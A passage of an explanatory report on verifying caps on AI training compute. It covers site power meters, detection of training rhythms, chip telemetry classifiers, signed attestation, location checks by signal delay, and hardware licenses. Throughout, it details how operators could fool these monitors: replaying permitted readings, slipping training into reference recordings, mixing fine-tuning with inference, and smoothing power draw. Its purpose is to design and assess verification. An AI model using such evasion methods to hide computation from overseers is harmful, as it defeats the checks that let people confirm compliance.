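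Meter error matters most under a strict cap. A meter that reads 2% low at a 10 MW site misses 200 kW, enough to run about 200 H100s, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in under five months. The main concern is a constant calibration error, because random errors largely cancel out over that time. The operator's own instruments may not be accurate enough. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstated the true draw, and had to correct the readings using more accurate sensors upstream.

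### How much work an energy total can hide

The energy total is a weak guide to undeclared work, because the energy cost of an operation is not fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how many operations an operator could add before the total became too high for the declared work to explain. The energy budget allows at most

H = [(r_max − r_min) × D + E] / r_h

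where D is the number of declared operations, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy that each might cost, E is the uncertainty about overhead such as idling and cooling, and r_h is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. A cheater runs the declared work as economically as possible. The verifier has to allow for an honest operator whose work costs more, and the difference pays for the hidden operations. These also have to fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free.

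Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on the A100, the H100's predecessor. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats, and by almost 2 depending on the numbers being multiplied. Even a verifier who could confirm the format of the declared work could not use the energy total to rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use an 8-bit format, which the A100 processes twice as fast as the declared 16-bit format. For hidden work in the 16-bit format, which is more realistic for training a frontier model, the bound is 0.66.

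Both figures are worst-case estimates that assume several conditions favor the cheater at once. In a test, the researchers hid work worth up to 0.41 of capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run, so the true worst case for 8-bit hidden work lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The verifier can lower the bound to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware to measure how much energy it uses, but only if the verifier can also observe the chip's clock speed. No method for observing clock speed is ready for use, and without it the bound stays at about 1. If the hidden work also has to consist of realistic language-model calculations, on a chip that is never cold, the bound drops to 0.059. Nobody has shown that this fraction would hold for a whole site of newer chips. If it did, a 10 MW site could still hide 10^24 operations in about 20 days.

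### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run spreads one job over thousands of chips. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data. The chips then exchange results, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. They do little arithmetic during the exchange, so their power use falls and rises together. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for smoothing these swings, gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The full cycle often takes about a second.

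When chips answer users' requests, their power use fluctuates at many frequencies, without a common rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the serving software adds and removes them at every step.

The rhythm can be strong enough to detect from outside the building. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) that grid instruments at the utility Dominion recorded a data center workload cycling at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

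### Tracking the rhythm

A simple test for one fixed frequency does not work well, because the length of a training step wanders. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a moving frequency. In their basic setup, the meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes, and the analysis has four steps:

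1. The software cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a spectrogram, a map of frequency against time.
2. It divides each value by the median of its frame and takes the logarithm. A frequency of ordinary strength now scores zero, and a general rise in power use no longer looks like a rhythm.
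3. It searches for the best path through the map, choosing one frequency per frame. A path gains points for strong frequencies and loses points for jumping between them.
4. It compares the path's score with a threshold. The researchers set this threshold from recordings of permitted work, so that only 1% of those would exceed it.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max { Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| }

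where N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j (numbered 1 to 23), L is the normalized strength from the second step, and λ is the penalty for moving by one frequency, which the researchers set to 1. In words, V is the average strength along the path minus the average penalty for jumps. A training rhythm that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path can bend to follow it. Inference has strong frequencies too, but they are scattered, so a path has to pay for many jumps to connect them. In one example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

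All the facility recordings in this study are simulated, because data center owners do not release measurements at that scale. To simulate training, Kimpson and colleagues used a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which draws on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. This makes the false-alarm rate especially uncertain, since the threshold depends on what permitted work looks like. Tests on a single chip cannot replace facility recordings, because a lone A100 has no other chips to exchange results with, and its training rhythm changed its power draw by only about 0.4%.

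In the simulation, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator did not try to hide them. A conventional fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm varied by 0.4 Hz.

A basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low phases of a one-second cycle cancel out, and detection falls to 32%. A meter that filters out frequencies too high for it to record properly would need about 3.4 readings a second.

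Existing grid recorders are much faster than this, reporting 30 or 60 times a second. But the logs that operators keep for their own purposes may be too slow. Meta's rack records, for example, are one-second averages taken every few seconds, which would fail both requirements.

### What it costs to disguise the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways an operator could disguise its training schedule, each at several strengths. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 cases. Random pauses, for example, hid at most 24% of five-minute recordings, and the setting that hid that many made training take 2.6 times as long.

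The exception was varying the amount of work from one training step to the next. The strongest form hid 73% of five-minute recordings without slowing the chips down. But a frontier run lasts for weeks or months, so the verifier can add up weak evidence from many recordings. The researchers combined the scores from successive recordings over a simulated day, using a test designed to raise a false alarm on at most one compliant site in a thousand. It caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would catch few of the rest, because the evidence did not grow on average for 25 of the 200 runs.

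The disguise also makes the model learn less from each calculation. In tests on a small language model with only 30 million parameters (numerical settings), the strongest form of the disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, and a form that was easier to detect needed 267% more. Better tuning reduced the 93% to 81%. The increase for a frontier model could be quite different. If it is similar, a violator would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, and either would make the violation easier to detect through other forms of monitoring.

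### Comparing a chip's current with a recording

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of a single H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The experiment tested an idea from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier records the permitted work on the operator's own chips and then flags anything that departs from the recording, so it doesn't need examples of prohibited work.

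Kimpson treated inference and idling as permitted work. The software describes each five-second window of current with 25 numbers. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work then scores how unusual the window is. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a second set of permitted recordings exceed. To avoid reacting to every unusual window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

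On the test day, Kimpson alternated permitted inference with episodes of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In separate recordings, the model flagged at least 99.9% of windows for each of five kinds of disguised training, although none of the disguises was designed to fool this detector.

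The method's weak point is the reference recording. An operator controls its chips while the verifier records them, so it could run training during the recording so that the monitor would later accept it. Kimpson found that including 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recording used to set the threshold was enough to stop the monitor from detecting the best-hidden run at all. The monitor also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would see nothing wrong.

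Honest mistakes can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idling out of both the model and the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which at least makes the mistake obvious. When idling was missing only from the model, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

A verifier can test for silent failure by running some training openly and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this known training, while the one that had missed every episode flagged 0.17% of it. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training. In the 90-second case, the monitor flagged more than 99% of known training but missed the hidden run, which shared the chip with permitted inference and looked much more like permitted work than open training does. A useful test would have to use training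 that resembles the hidden training the verifier is worried about.

Inspectors would also need to confirm that no training runs during the reference recording. They would need to repeat the recording on several days, because a reference taken from about four minutes of one day flagged 29% of permitted inference on other days.

### Teaching a classifier to recognize training

The more common approach is to train a classifier on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) did this using a probe that sampled the current of one H200 about 10 million times a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each during training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current, the classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for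 models absent from its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip uses less power during the part of each step when it updates the model's weights.

They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They taught the classifier three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. The other disguise mixed a light form of fine-tuning into a long stream of inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

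A classifier may not work well on a different operator's workloads. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of a classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's data and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labeled every window of permitted prompt processing as training. The version without those examples mislabeled only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three runs completely.

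Comparing power use with a reference recording avoids this problem as long as the reference covers every permitted workload, but the alarms are less specific. Kimpson's monitor signaled an alarm almost constantly during harmless non-AI work because that work was not in the declaration. An operator that serves many models and changes them often would have a lot to declare and record, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

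### From one chip to ten thousand

One alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it comes to about 1,100 alarms an hour. The true rate could be far higher, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and the alarm occurred during that time. The monitor raised no alarms during the remaining half hour or less of permitted inference, but such a short test is compatible with as many as 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour across the site.

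Inspectors could not investigate every false alarm, so the verifier would have to pool alarms across chips. A sizeable prohibited run occupies many chips at once. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment at the lower rate, and about 175 at the higher rate. Diverting 5% of the chips to training would add roughly 500 alarms, which would stand out in either case.

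This calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent, but often they won't be. If an operator switches all its chips to a new model that is missing from the reference, thousands of alarms could start together. The verifier would then need a second kind of evidence before accusing anyone, such as a training rhythm at the site's main meter or a successful rerun of the declared work. Even when an alarm is confirmed, the verifier has to consider how likely a violation was beforehand.

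Monitoring every chip is a much larger job than metering a building. It would take thousands of probes inside the servers, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site. Neither they nor Kimpson tested whether one probe could cover several chips.

### Innocent loads that resemble training

A site meter can detect a training-like rhythm in power use, but other loads can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including a repetitive non-AI program, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker each scored all five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. Some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of stored prompts, could also be mistaken for training. A verifier could list each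 site's harmless rhythms in advance, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments, but an operator who knew the list could disguise training as one of them.

The tracker also cannot distinguish permitted training from prohibited training. Most run caps allow small runs, and a site may have several in progress. The tracker would detect their rhythms too, but not how much computation each run has used. It is therefore most useful at sites that have declared only inference.

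### Batteries and smoothing software

Operators have legitimate reasons to smooth out the regular swings in their power draw. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at almost 67 MW, enough to disturb a grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company now limits a site's power fluctuations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a band that includes every frequency the tracker searches. The limit would rarely affect a 10 MW site, but it gives operators of the largest training clusters a reason to install smoothing.

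Data centers can smooth their power draw in several ways. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes supercapacitors, which absorb swings shorter than a second, and chip firmware that makes power draw rise and fall gradually. *EasyRider* describes energy storage that spreads millisecond changes in power draw over thirty seconds or more.

A data center can use a battery to flatten the load from training. A verifier can still detect the fluctuations by placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or by metering the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

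Software smoothing is harder to get around. Ardestani and colleagues had Meta's chips perform dummy calculations during the pauses in training, which removed the pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%. Moving the meter closer to the chips does not bring the pulses back, because the chips themselves do the dummy work. The tracker detected every simulated run in which the operator filled in the pauses, but it has not been tested on a real cluster with smoothing like Meta's. That is probably the most important test remaining, because the smoothing already exists and reduces performance far less than the disguises in the simulation.

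### Training without a regular rhythm

The tracker searches for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but some training has slower cycles. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measured cycles from one second to tens of seconds, and *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a chip whose power cycled about once every 20 seconds. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames. A slow cycle with abrupt changes also produces faster overtones, some of which might fall within the present range, but Kimpson and colleagues tested only runs whose basic cycle is within that range.

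They also left out training in which the chips do not work in lockstep at all. Comparing measurements with those recorded during permitted work might still catch it, because this method does not rely on a site-wide rhythm, but it would require a probe on every chip.

### What a meter reveals to a rival

A slow meter on the main supply cable exposes the site's general activity. A rival with access to the readings could probably tell when a large training run began, how often it stopped and how long each step took. This information is commercially useful but reveals little about the model.

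Fast sensors close to a chip can reveal more sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and numerical settings, and others that reconstructed users' text. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of energy totals, mention an attack that worked out a model's design from the magnetic field of the chip alone. These attacks used different instruments from the meters proposed for verification, and none of the metering studies measured how much their own recordings would reveal.

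The verifier can reduce the risk by using the slowest instrument that is adequate. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95% accurate when they cut the sampling rate from 10 million to 38,000 readings a second. A site meter for the tracker could work with two readings a second.

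## Reports from the chips themselves: location and usage telemetry

AI chips measure their own power draw, temperature and activity, because operators need these figures to run a data center. If operators shared them, a verifier would have readings from every chip without attaching probes. But the readings pass through hardware and software that the operator controls, so a verifier who relies on them has to stop the operator from altering them. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues use instruments outside the chip.

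### What a chip can report

Nvidia's chips report measurements through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which runs on the server that houses them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of its counters: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing between chip and server in each direction. Every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the job. The paper cites another method that uses more detailed counters and makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. Other Nvidia software can also measure traffic on the direct links between chips.

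A chip can also identify itself with a cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds in. The verifier has to work out the chip's location from how quickly it answers, because it can't rely on GPS as a phone does. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake.

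The nine counters contain no model weights, training data or code, so they expose much less than a software inspection would. A rival who received them would still learn when an operator trains models, as it could from a site meter, and also how many chips the training uses.

### From the counter to the verifier

A power reading starts with a sensor that measures the current. Firmware (low-level software stored on the chip's board) converts the measurement to watts. The driver, which runs on the server's main processor, fetches the figure, and NVML passes it to a monitoring program. That program adds the time and the chip's serial number and sends the record to the verifier, who compares it with the operator's declaration.

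The operator owns the server and can interfere at most of these points. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could report made-up readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say their results hold only if special hardware protects the readings. The software and network safeguards in this table come from Rahman and Tajdari.

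| Point in the chain | How a report could become false | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and circuit board | Someone physically alters the hardware | Seals and inspections |
| Firmware and driver | Software returns invented figures | A route for the readings that the operator's software cannot change |
| Monitoring program | The operator substitutes a version that labels everything as permitted | Secure boot, which lets the hardware start only approved software |
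| Network | The operator resends old reports or sends those of another chip | A signature from a key inside the chip, covering a new random number each time |
| Anywhere | No report arrives | A rule that long silence leads to an inspection |

Most chips in use lack some of this protection. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and a resourceful operator can modify the chips or present simulated ones. The paper examines computation times and memory use for evidence that does not depend on trusted firmware. A chip busy with a hidden job should be slower at a test task or have less memory free for it.

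A verifier can also compare the chips' power reports with an outside measurement. Rahman and Tajdari did this for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, using a household smart plug. At a declared data center, the chips' total reported power should match the site's meter after allowing for cooling and other equipment. If 10,000 chips each reported 300 watts while drawing 700, the gap would be 4 MW. The comparison would not detect a false report with the right total, such as a replayed recording of a permitted job that uses as much power as the hidden one.

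### What a signed report proves

An attestation is a signed report that a device makes about itself. Each chip leaves the factory with a private key, a secret number stored in its circuits, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a random number. The chip combines this number with a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, signs the result with its private key and returns it. Anyone with the public key can confirm the signature, and an old answer will fail the check because the random number is new each time.

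A valid answer shows that a device with that chip's key replied after the request and reported a particular firmware version. The firmware could still have flaws, and a sensor reading could have been inaccurate before the chip signed it. The check also doesn't cover chips that the operator never declared.

Even what it does prove depends on two assumptions. The first is that the key has stayed inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place. The second is that the manufacturer is honest, since it could issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist. Export officials checking a domestic company's products can probably accept the second assumption, but a rival government may not.

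### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Signal delay puts a limit on distance that no software can evade. The verifier runs a server, known as a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance between them is at most

d = v × (T − p) / 2

where T is the round-trip time, p is the shortest time in which the chip could produce its signature, and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have traveled. If T is 2 milliseconds and p is negligible, the chip is within 300 km, taking v as the speed of light in a vacuum (300,000 km/s). Light in glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would put the chip within about 200 km. A cautious verifier would use 300 km, because radio signals through air travel at almost the full speed of light.

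Real networks make the estimate looser. Suppose that a chip is 100 km from the landmark, the cable between them takes a 150 km route, and the equipment along the way adds half a millisecond. The reply takes 2 milliseconds, so the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 300 km. Extra delay always makes a chip seem farther away. A quick reply can therefore confirm that a chip is in the right region, but a slow one doesn't prove that it has left. With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

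In experiments, Kohls and colleagues (2022) located devices this way with a median error below 100 km. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fiber, a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay is enough to cause an error of that size.

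This is precise enough to detect smuggling between distant countries. A chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia and moved to southern China, roughly 2,500 km away, could not reply to a Malaysian landmark in less than about 17 milliseconds. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also found the method precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than GPS, and harder to fool than GPS.

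Verifying a compute cap requires more precision than a 20-mile radius, which covers more than 3,200 square kilometers, enough for a declared data center and many undeclared buildings. Putting a landmark inside the data center helps only somewhat, because the time a chip takes to sign also varies, and a difference of a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 15 km. Inspectors would still have to confirm which building the chip is in.

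The test also locates the key, but the computing may happen elsewhere. Voltgrid News, again at second hand, reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A chip that is in a permitted place may still be working for someone far away, since customers routinely rent chips over the internet.

### Running a location system

Locating chips by signal delay needs little new equipment. The online magazine AI Frontiers reports in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks.

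Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen's *Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026) compares signal delay with inventory software, video inspections, mail-in inspections and other ways of establishing location. They conclude that signal delay is the most robust of the remote methods and scales better than sending inspectors everywhere, though they still want inspectors to follow up the leads it produces. They think it would help enforce export controls at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

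They also want one body to track where every chip is supposed to be, even after a resale, and a certified third party to run the landmarks, so that sellers aren't reporting on their own customers. The central list also matters because many chips that fail to report will have an innocent explanation. If 1% of a million registered chips were broken, in storage or offline on a given day, the verifier would have 10,000 to account for.

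Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a design in which systems sold to the same buyer keep checking that they are still near one another, so the buyer cannot move one without moving its neighbors too. The design doesn't need the systems' geographic location, so it discloses less about the site, but the systems would still pass the check if the buyer moved all of them together.

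### Distinguishing training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the nine counters could show what a chip is doing, which its location cannot. They ran about 160 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200, a data center chip newer than the H100. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 in which the training was disguised. The others were inference and non-AI work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

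The software summarizes each 30-second stretch of readings with statistics such as average power and how regularly the readings repeat. A random forest, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, then labels the stretch as training or something else. It labeled 98.2% of stretches correctly, identifying 98.9% of training and mislabeling 3.06% of other work as training.

The test runs were not in the classifier's training data, but other runs of the same workload often were, including disguised ones. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they devised new disguises, tested them against the existing classifier and then retrained it. They also left out one disguise at a time during retraining and measured how often the classifier detected it.

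| Round | Disguises | Caught by the existing classifier | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uneven or reduced activity | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, imitation of non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Training spread across a server | 71–100% | 100% |
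| 5 | Disguises designed with full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used that disguise. The often-quoted range of 43–87% applies when a cheater has studied an earlier version of the classifier and uses a method that the new version was not trained on. A verifier could make this kind of evasion harder by keeping the classifier secret and retraining it often.

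The only disguise that escaped detection more than half the time mixed light fine-tuning of an existing model into a stream of inference. A similar disguise was also the hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe to detect. This mixing slows training, however. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so if a chip processes 20 batches of inference for every batch of training, only about 13% of its work is training. A training run would need almost eight times as many chips or take almost eight times as long.

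Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier has the advantage in the long run, because training takes three times as much computation per piece of text as serving users, and no disguise can remove that difference. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the verifier does not know how much text a chip has processed. A chip that trains slowly can use as much energy per second as one that serves users quickly.

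Accuracy barely fell on chip models the classifier hadn't seen before. When it was trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it scored above 99% every time. But classifiers trained on a single consumer card often did worse than chance on data center chips, so a verifier needs training data from many kinds of hardware. All nine models came from Nvidia, and the result may not hold for Google's or Huawei's chips. The largest test ran on eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. Larger runs could well be easier to detect because their chips exchange more data, but this is an extrapolation.

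As with current probes, the verifier would have to pool flags across chips. On a site with 10,000 chips doing permitted work, the classifier would flag about 306 at any moment. If the operator diverted 500 of them and the classifier caught 43% of those, the number of flags would rise to about 506. However, an unfamiliar permitted workload could produce the same rise.

The classifier, like the tracker for site meters, cannot distinguish permitted training from prohibited training. Under a share cap, it would also miss capabilities research that consists of running models.

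### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that collects telemetry from its customers' chips. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programs that will require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia told Martin that the aim was to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

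Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. It also reports that customers can use the tool to prove which chips they have and where those chips are when the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, audits them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the tool estimates location from server telemetry and signal delay.

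Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. It will continue to check some sites in person. Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, the signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Researchers have demonstrated signed replies on the older H100, so the limit is probably in the software Nvidia supports rather than in the chips. For now, the signed reports exclude a large part of the existing stock of chips.

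The tool is a useful start on locating declared chips under a compute cap. But its stated purpose is to find smuggled hardware, and the requirement does not cover cloud companies in the United States, where much of the world's AI computing takes place.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the bill as introduced would require exporters of high-performance AI chips to include a security mechanism, such as periodic location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Transformer says that version gave exporters 180 days to comply.

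The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The department could choose signal-delay checks or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. The requirement applies to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries.

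In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had agreed in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's summary. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. The November requirement supports Foster's account for basic tracking, but not necessarily for tracking that can withstand a determined smuggler.

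The bill has not become law. In November, negotiators were considering it for the annual defense bill, and Voltgrid News described it as still before lawmakers on November 30. Even if it passes, it will cover only part of what a cap would need, because it deals with the location of exported chips. China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States, and no one would learn what a chip is computing.

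### Chips that enforce the limit

Telemetry can show that a violation has happened, and manufacturers could also design chips that make violations harder. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include usage licenses, five include limits on the connections between chips, and four include a way to switch chips off.

A usage license is a signed permission that expires. The chip's firmware checks the license and stops or slows the chip if the operator has no valid renewal. James Petrie published a design in 2024 that would add this to existing chips through a firmware update. A diverted chip would become useless once its license expired, even if the regulator could not reach it, provided that nobody had defeated the firmware.

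The longer a license lasts, the more computation a violator can do before the chips stop. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s with new 30-day licenses could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 1% of a 10^27 limit but 13 times the 10^24 limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. A license for a fixed number of operations would limit the total more directly.

Limits on connections between groups of chips slow training more than inference, because chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, while inference sends out little more than text. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each exchange between groups carries two bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabytes. A fast link of 400 gigabits per second carries that in 4 seconds. If the hardware allows only 1 gigabit per second, the same exchange takes almost 27 minutes, and a run of 100,000 steps with one exchange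 per step would spend about five years on communication. But if a better training method needs only one exchange every hundred steps, the total falls to less than three weeks. Like a fixed FLOP threshold, such a limit therefore weakens as algorithms improve.

A remote shut-off is a command, sent over a network, that disables a chip. It acts faster than an expiring license, but an operator intent on breaking the agreement can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. It also poses the greatest risk of these controls to honest operators, because an attacker who obtained the necessary key could shut down a whole data center. Licenses pose a milder version of this risk, since a failure or political dispute at the licensing office could stop chips that hospitals and power companies rely on.

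### How long the hardware would take

The quickest options use features that chips already have. IAPS estimates that a location system could be ready in as little as six months, with a firmware update costing less than a million dollars, according to Transformer. Petrie, drawing on experience as a firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would not take Nvidia much work.

Changing the chip itself typically takes two to three years, and operators then still have to replace their old chips. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, chips made before the change would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. A stock cap would slow this turnover by limiting growth. If operators kept their total constant and replaced a fifth of their chips each year, about half of the old chips would remain after three years.

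An agreement that began soon would need other ways to deal with the old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that measurements outside the chip might cover hardware without built-in security, but they leave open whether this would work in every case. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others would need large investments in new verification equipment.

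### China's objections and Nvidia's replies

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. It argued that such functions would give hackers a way in, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, since foreign customers who fear American control may buy from Huawei instead.

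*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which restricts a chip to certain places. The group describes this as a ban on both, but the quoted wording only means that the law does not require them, so manufacturers could still add them. Transformer is right that timing a signed reply involves neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

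That answers the technical objection, but China would still have to trust Nvidia about what else is in the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a buyer cannot inspect them all. Nvidia also signs the firmware, so if the US government ordered it to sign an update with a new function, the chips would accept the update as genuine. A Chinese operator could refuse to install updates, but under an agreement that relies on current firmware, refusal would look like cheating.

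The same dependence makes the evidence easier to dispute. Suppose American officials accuse China of secret training and produce signed reports from Nvidia chips. China could reply that an American company controls the certificates and could have helped fabricate the reports. Nor could China rely on signed reports from chips in the United States, because Washington might pressure the manufacturer to certify false ones. American officials would have the same doubts about reports from Huawei chips in China. Attestation can therefore help a government police companies that use chips made under its own laws, but between rival governments it needs a source of trust that neither side controls alone.

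### Modules that both sides can inspect

The usual proposal is to move the monitoring from the AI chip to a much simpler device. In a 2025 design for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and colleagues put a separate processor next to the AI chip to monitor its use, and an enclosure protects both from tampering. The design would be open so that experts from every party could check it for hidden functions. The processor could use older and larger circuits than the AI chip, which makes it more practical to examine.

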